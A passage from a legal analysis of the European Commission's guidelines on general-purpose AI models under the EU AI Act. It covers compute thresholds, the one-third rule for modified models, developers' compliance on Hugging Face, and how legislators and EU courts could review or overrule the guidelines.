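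Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They add that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much compute a company used. The guidelines have the same weakness, since every threshold in them depends on a figure that the developer calculates.

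### What developers have changed

There is little evidence that the guidelines have changed how companies behave. The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice. The prospect of closer scrutiny for non-signatories may have encouraged them, but they may also have wanted a ready-made way to comply or good relations with the regulator. But Euractiv found that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none for their training summaries, which the law requires them to publish. At least some companies seem to have waited for enforcement, even where the law was clear.

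Smaller developers are easier to observe because many publish their models on Hugging Face with a description, or card. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the platform's public repositories of models, datasets and applications for explicit references to the Act. They included repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine began. Two coders classified every match independently and agreed in 96% of cases. They discarded many false hits, mostly from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

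About one in 3,000 cards mentioned the Act (1,394 of more than 4.2 million), as did 41 discussion threads and 132 descriptions of code changes. In 1,129 of the cards, the owner claimed to comply with the Act or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how. Only nine cards argued that all or part of the Act did not apply.

One of those nine shows both the guidelines' influence and how readers can misunderstand them. The owner wrote that the model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold "targets models trained with more than" 10^23 FLOP. That threshold comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and is only indicative. The mistake is understandable because official communication has blurred the same distinction. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a repost of an August 2025 announcement,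 says that general-purpose models "are defined as" those above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language.

The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said in a discussion thread that they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. This was a change in conduct, but they cited the Act, not the guidelines. The models date from 2022, so the duties in Chapter V would not have applied to them until August 2027.

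Mojica-Hanke and colleagues regard the small number of references to the Act as a gap in compliance documentation that needs urgent attention. Much of it may have a more innocent explanation, because many repositories contain datasets, demonstrations, small models or lightly fine-tuned versions of other people's models, and under the guidelines' one-third rule few modifiers become providers. The study cannot distinguish owners who read the guidelines and correctly concluded that they had no duties from owners who had never heard of the Act, since neither would have reason to mention it. The researchers searched for the Act's name but not for the guidelines, and they did not compare behaviour before and after July 2025. They also could not observe decisions that leave no public trace, such as keeping a training run below the threshold or excluding the EU in a licence agreement.

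### Guidelines that other authorities apply

The Commission published two other sets of guidelines in February 2025, one on the definition of an AI system and one on prohibited practices. They are also non-binding, but national authorities do most of the enforcement in these areas.

The definition matters because software that is not an AI system escapes nearly all of the Act. The Commission excludes some simple statistical methods, such as using a historical average as a forecast. More controversially, it also excludes established methods, including linear and logistic regression, when systems use them for mathematical optimisation. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay a loan, from a weighted combination of factors. It is a standard machine-learning technique, and recital 12 includes machine learning among the methods that make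 software an AI system. Lenders widely use it to score borrowers, a use the Act lists as high-risk. A bank could cite the guidelines to argue that its scoring model is exempt, though a national authority could reply that the passage concerns optimisation and does not cover predictions about people.

The guidelines on prohibited practices raise a similar dispute. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not specify what data the system must use. The Commission limits the ban to biometric data, such as faces and voices, so under its reading an employer may not analyse a worker's tone of voice for signs of anger but may analyse the wording of the worker's emails. The Commission relies on the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which does mention biometric data. Critics can answer that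 legislators did not use that term in the ban.

In these disputes, a company cannot assume that the Commission's interpretation will decide its case. A national authority may give the guidelines great weight and still disagree with them, and authorities in two countries may disagree with each other. The division between national and Commission enforcement is not complete, because the Commission can now also enforce the rules on prohibited practices in some cases, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National enforcement has started slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, according to a parliamentary briefing that 高 cites.

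The July 2026 guidelines on transparency raise the same difficulty over the word "deepfake". The Act defines it as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic", but does not specify how attentive or well informed that person is. The Commission can give its interpretation, but in most cases national authorities will decide whether a particular video needed a label.

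## Whether legislators and courts can check the guidelines

No national authority enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so any outside check on these guidelines has to come from Parliament and the Council or from the EU courts.

### The case against setting thresholds by guidance

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), legislators may delegate only non-essential elements of a law to the Commission. The question of who must obey the law is arguably essential, which would explain why the Act gives the Commission no power to amend the definition of a general-purpose model. If that definition is too important for a delegated act, it is hard to see why the Commission should be able to set a numerical threshold for it in a document that neither Parliament nor the Council can block.

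The contrast with the higher threshold, which Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust only by delegated act, makes the problem easier to see:

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP and the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 51(2) of the Act | Paragraphs 17 and 63 of the guidelines |
| Who can change it | Legislators, or the Commission by delegated act | The Commission |
| Who can block the Commission's change | Parliament or Council | Nobody |
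| Effect of exceeding it | Legal presumption that the provider must rebut | Indication of how the Commission will classify the case |
| Decision a company can contest | Yes, under Article 52 | None until the Commission takes enforcement action |

The difference in legal effect somewhat weakens this comparison. To fine a company for breaching Chapter V, the Commission would have to prove that the model fits the Act's definition, and showing that its training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP would not be enough.

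The comparison is more damaging for modified models with systemic risk, where the guidelines do contain a presumption. In a footnote, the European Commission states that, in the absence of a delegated act, only the statutory threshold and its own one-third rule can trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Commission thus acknowledges that delegated acts are the way to change these triggers, but in the same sentence it adds the one-third rule without a delegated act.

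*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the guidelines as "effectively creating a de facto standard for compliance", although it does not call them unlawful. *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice* warns more generally that guidance issued after a law can slightly change the meaning of the binding rule, and so change how far the rule interferes with fundamental rights. This is less troubling than guidance that replaces legislation altogether, because a binding rule still exists.

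Two prominent accusations of overreach concern the code of practice, not the guidelines. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the code's third draft for adding duties that the Act does not contain, such as having outsiders assess systemic risks before a model's release. Ebers also objected that the drafters worked without procedural rules, input from Parliament or oversight by member states. Meta refused to sign the final code, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the company cited legal uncertainties and measures beyond the Act's scope.

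Ebers' point that even a binding implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law also applies to the guidelines, since a non-binding document can hardly do more. His procedural complaints apply less well, because the Commission wrote the guidelines itself, consulted the public and presented a version to member states.

### The case for ordinary interpretation

To enforce the chapter, the Commission needs a working test for which models it covers. If the Commission had not published the 10^23 figure, companies would have had to guess what the test was. Henna Virkkunen made a version of this argument when the guidelines came out. In EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, she presents them as giving companies legal certainty about the scope of their obligations.

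The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines, and companies can argue for an exception to either compute test. A binding threshold would be more certain but would probably make exceptions harder to argue for.

Another advantage of guidelines, at least in principle, is that the Commission can revise them quickly. In 2025 it raised its proposed threshold tenfold within three months, whereas a delegated act changing the 10^25 figure would first have to wait out the objection period. So far the Commission has made little use of this flexibility. Easy revision also has a drawback for companies, since a developer planning a long training run cannot be sure that the threshold will be the same when the run ends.

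The defence seems persuasive for the 10^23 figure, which supplies a test for a definition that nobody could apply without one. It is weaker for the presumption about modified models, because legislators had provided a specific procedure for that kind of change.

### Asking a court to annul the guidelines

Suppose a company takes the model with 8 billion parameters from the earlier example and trains it on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly text in smaller European languages. This takes about 2.6×10^23 FLOP, or 37% of the original compute, which is over the one-third threshold. The company thinks it has no duties as a provider because the model does the same things as before, only in more languages. What can it do to contest those duties?

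Under Article 263 TFEU, the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, can annul the guidelines only if they were intended to have binding legal effects. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-16/16 P* (2018), usually called *Belgium v Commission*. Belgium sought to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, which it called a hidden directive. Belgium argued that the recommendation had indirect legal effects because member states had to try to comply with it and national courts had to take it into account.

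The court dismissed the case without examining whether the recommendation was lawful. It held that an alleged breach of the EU's division of powers was not enough to make a non-binding act open to challenge. Courts make an exception for an act that is a recommendation only in name, which they determine from its content, its context and the powers of the institution that issued it. The gambling recommendation used mostly non-mandatory language and expressly left member states free to regulate, so the exception did not apply.

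Bobek (2017), the court's adviser in *Belgium v Commission*, found many signs that the Commission intended to produce legal effects and induce compliance, according to CMS's *Court of Justice rejects call to annul Online Gambling Guidelines*. His reasoning would help the fine-tuning company, but the judges did not follow it.

France won under this exception in 1993, when the court annulled a Commission communication about state-owned companies (*France v Commission*, C-325/91). The Commission had presented the communication as an explanation of an existing directive, but it required governments to submit financial data every year, which the directive did not. The closest parallel in the AI guidelines is the statement that companies outside the code of practice "will have to report" their measures. The Commission's role as sole enforcer would also help the company, because the Commission had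 no comparable power over gambling operators.

Still, a direct challenge would probably fail. The disclaimer in paragraph 9 would count against the company. A private company must also show that the act affects it directly, which Belgium, as a member state, did not have to do. The deadline for bringing an action is two months, so it has almost certainly passed for the 2025 text. If the Commission formally adopts or amends the guidelines, a new period might begin, at least for the parts it changes.

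### Questions from national courts

Questions about the guidelines can also reach the Court of Justice through national courts. Under Article 267 TFEU, a national judge can ask the Court whether an EU act is valid or how to interpret it. In *Belgium v Commission*, the Court confirmed that this procedure covers all acts of the EU institutions "without exception", citing its 1989 judgment in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88).

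Salvatore Grimaldi relied on Commission recommendations when he sought to have Belgium recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease. The court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to consider them, especially where they clarified other rules. The fine-tuning company can therefore expect a national judge to consider the guidelines before deciding whether it is a provider.

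*FBF* (C-911/19) shows how a company or trade association can get the EU's Court of Justice to review non-binding guidelines. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor their retail products, and the French supervisor announced that it would apply them. The French banking federation challenged that announcement in a French court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. In 2021 the Court confirmed that nobody could seek direct annulment of the guidelines, but it agreed to review their validity. It examined in some detail whether the authority had stayed within the powers legislators had given it, and concluded that it had.

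Such a review had succeeded earlier that year, when the court declared a recommendation by the same banking authority partly invalid in *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (C-501/18). This was the first time it had done so with a non-binding act of this kind. For the AI guidelines, the equivalent question would be whether "practical implementation" in Article 96 covers setting compute thresholds for who is a provider.

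Unlike the French federation, the fine-tuning company has no national decision to challenge, because no national authority will fine anyone under Chapter V or announce that it applies the guidelines. A question could still reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg through a private dispute. For example, a customer might refuse to pay for a modified model because the supplier had not provided the documentation that the Act requires of providers, and the judge would have to decide whether the supplier was a provider.

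The 2026 amendment may have opened another route to court review. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over many AI systems whose developer also provides the underlying general-purpose model. If a national authority took action against the fine-tuning company over a chatbot built on its modified model, the company could reply that only the AI Office may supervise the chatbot. To settle this, a national court would need to know whether the model is general-purpose and whether the company is its provider. This company would have to argue the opposite of what it believes, but another might make the argument willingly.

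### Complying or waiting for a decision

The remaining option is to wait for a Commission decision and contest it. How long that takes depends on the type of model.

The Act gives providers a formal procedure for contesting a model's classification as having systemic risk. If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons, and the provider can challenge it in the General Court. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, a provider with new reasons can also request a reassessment after six months.

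Paragraph 37 of the guidelines makes this procedure harder for providers. To rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, they must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" it. The Act requires sufficiently substantiated arguments but does not use the word "manifestly", which appears in a similar provision of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. A court could decide that the Commission has set too high a standard.

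Large technology companies regularly use this kind of procedure. Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reports that Apple failed to keep the Digital Markets Act from applying to iOS and its App Store. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports that Meta had won part of a case a month earlier. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the issues in a dispute over another classification, as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. Technius contested the legality of the underlying rules and raised legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard. The case dates from 2024, and the court ruled in October 2026.

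The fine-tuning company has no such procedure, because its original model has no systemic risk. Neither the Act nor the guidelines let it apply for a decision that it is not a provider. It can ask the AI Office for an opinion, but it probably could not challenge an informal reply.

The company can comply with the limited duties of a modifier. This may cost much less than a lawsuit, but the company then has no decision to contest and never finds out whether its interpretation was right.

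Otherwise, the company can do nothing and wait for the Commission to write, which may never happen. If the Commission does write, its first letter will probably be a request for information, and it is unclear whether the company could challenge that request in court. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Parliament and the Council have now specified that a "simple request" is voluntary, and that a request made by formal decision must mention the right to court review. They did not add this wording to Article 91, which covers models. The company may therefore have to wait until the Commission orders corrective measures or imposes a fine before it can go to court.

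The company would then have a reasonably strong case in court. The judges interpret the Act themselves and do not have to follow the guidelines. The company could also ask them to disregard the one-third rule as unlawful. Article 277 TFEU allows this plea of illegality even after the deadline for direct challenges has passed. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It would probably give the Commission more latitude on technical judgements, such as whether new languages amount to a significant change in capabilities. But the lawsuit would not automatically suspend the decision, and the company would have spent the intervening years exposed to a fine.

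Most companies in this position will probably comply. The largest developers can afford litigation but are far above the thresholds, and smaller companies near the thresholds have little reason to spend years in court over documentation. The one-third rule may therefore remain untested in court even if many companies think it is wrong.

Third parties have even fewer options. A rightholder who objects to the Commission's leniency towards incomplete training summaries cannot easily have the guidelines annulled or force the Commission to open a case. The Act gives companies that build on a provider's model a formal right to complain about that provider, but it does not give rightholders this right.

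### How far the guidelines bind the Commission

The guidelines also restrict the Commission. The leading case is *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), a 2005 judgment on a cartel in district heating pipes. The Commission had calculated the fines under guidelines it published after much of the conduct had taken place. The Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes such rules limits its own discretion and may not depart from them in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A departure can also breach legitimate expectations.

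A company that fine-tunes a model using 20% of its original training compute can rely on this principle. If the Commission treated the company as a provider, it would have to explain why the case was exceptional, for instance because the company had removed the model's safeguards. If the Commission gave no such reason, the company could ask the court to annul the decision.

This protection has limits. Because the guidelines call their thresholds indicative, the Commission can often depart from a number while still following the text. It can also change its policy for the future. The pipe manufacturers lost on this point because the court found they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines. Guidelines also cannot override the Act, so a court could find that a company has duties even if the Commission had told it otherwise. That company would have a good argument against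 a fine, but not against having to comply from then on.

By early December 2026, no reported case had concerned the guidelines, and the courts had hardly begun to deal with generative AI. Pliauškaitė's review of November's events, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, said that Europe's first generative AI case had reached the Court of Justice. The Commission had also had little time to make decisions that a company could challenge. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of enforcement in mid-October.

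### What legislators changed in 2026

The European Parliament and the Council can overrule the guidelines by changing the law. They had an opportunity soon after the guidelines were published, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The version they adopted the following summer left the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged and did not mention the 10^23 threshold or the one-third rule. It also kept the Commission's delegated power over the 10^25 threshold and the right of Parliament and the Council to block its use.

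Legislators amended only one provision in Chapter V, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. It now assesses whether the code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Legislators reasoned that codes do not need such approval because their legal effect is limited. The change rules out the binding code that Ebers had worried about, but it also removes the committee vote that approval would have involved. Under Article 56(9), which was not amended, the Commission can still impose common rules by implementing act if there is no adequate code.

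Legislators made a similar change for high-risk AI systems. The Commission was supposed to adopt an implementing act with a template for the plans that companies use to monitor their systems after sale. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. Legislators evidently accept guidance as a substitute for binding acts, at least on how companies should comply.

Parliament and the Council were more careful about who has to comply. The definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk, was so unclear that it risked covering too many systems, so they rewrote it in the Act itself. They also allowed the Commission to relax some requirements for high-risk systems where other product laws give equivalent protection, but it must specify those systems in a delegated act. Both choices support the critics of the guidelines, because legislators either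 settled the scope of the duties themselves or kept the power to veto the Commission's decision.

The legislators' silence on general-purpose models is harder to interpret. They may have been satisfied with the thresholds, or they may have wanted to avoid reopening a difficult compromise in a law they were trying to finish before August 2026. A court would probably not treat the omission as approval. But the Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, so legislators can act fairly quickly when they agree a definition needs correcting. They would normally need a proposal from the Commission, because under the EU treaties Parliament and the Council can ask for new legislation but usually cannot initiate it.
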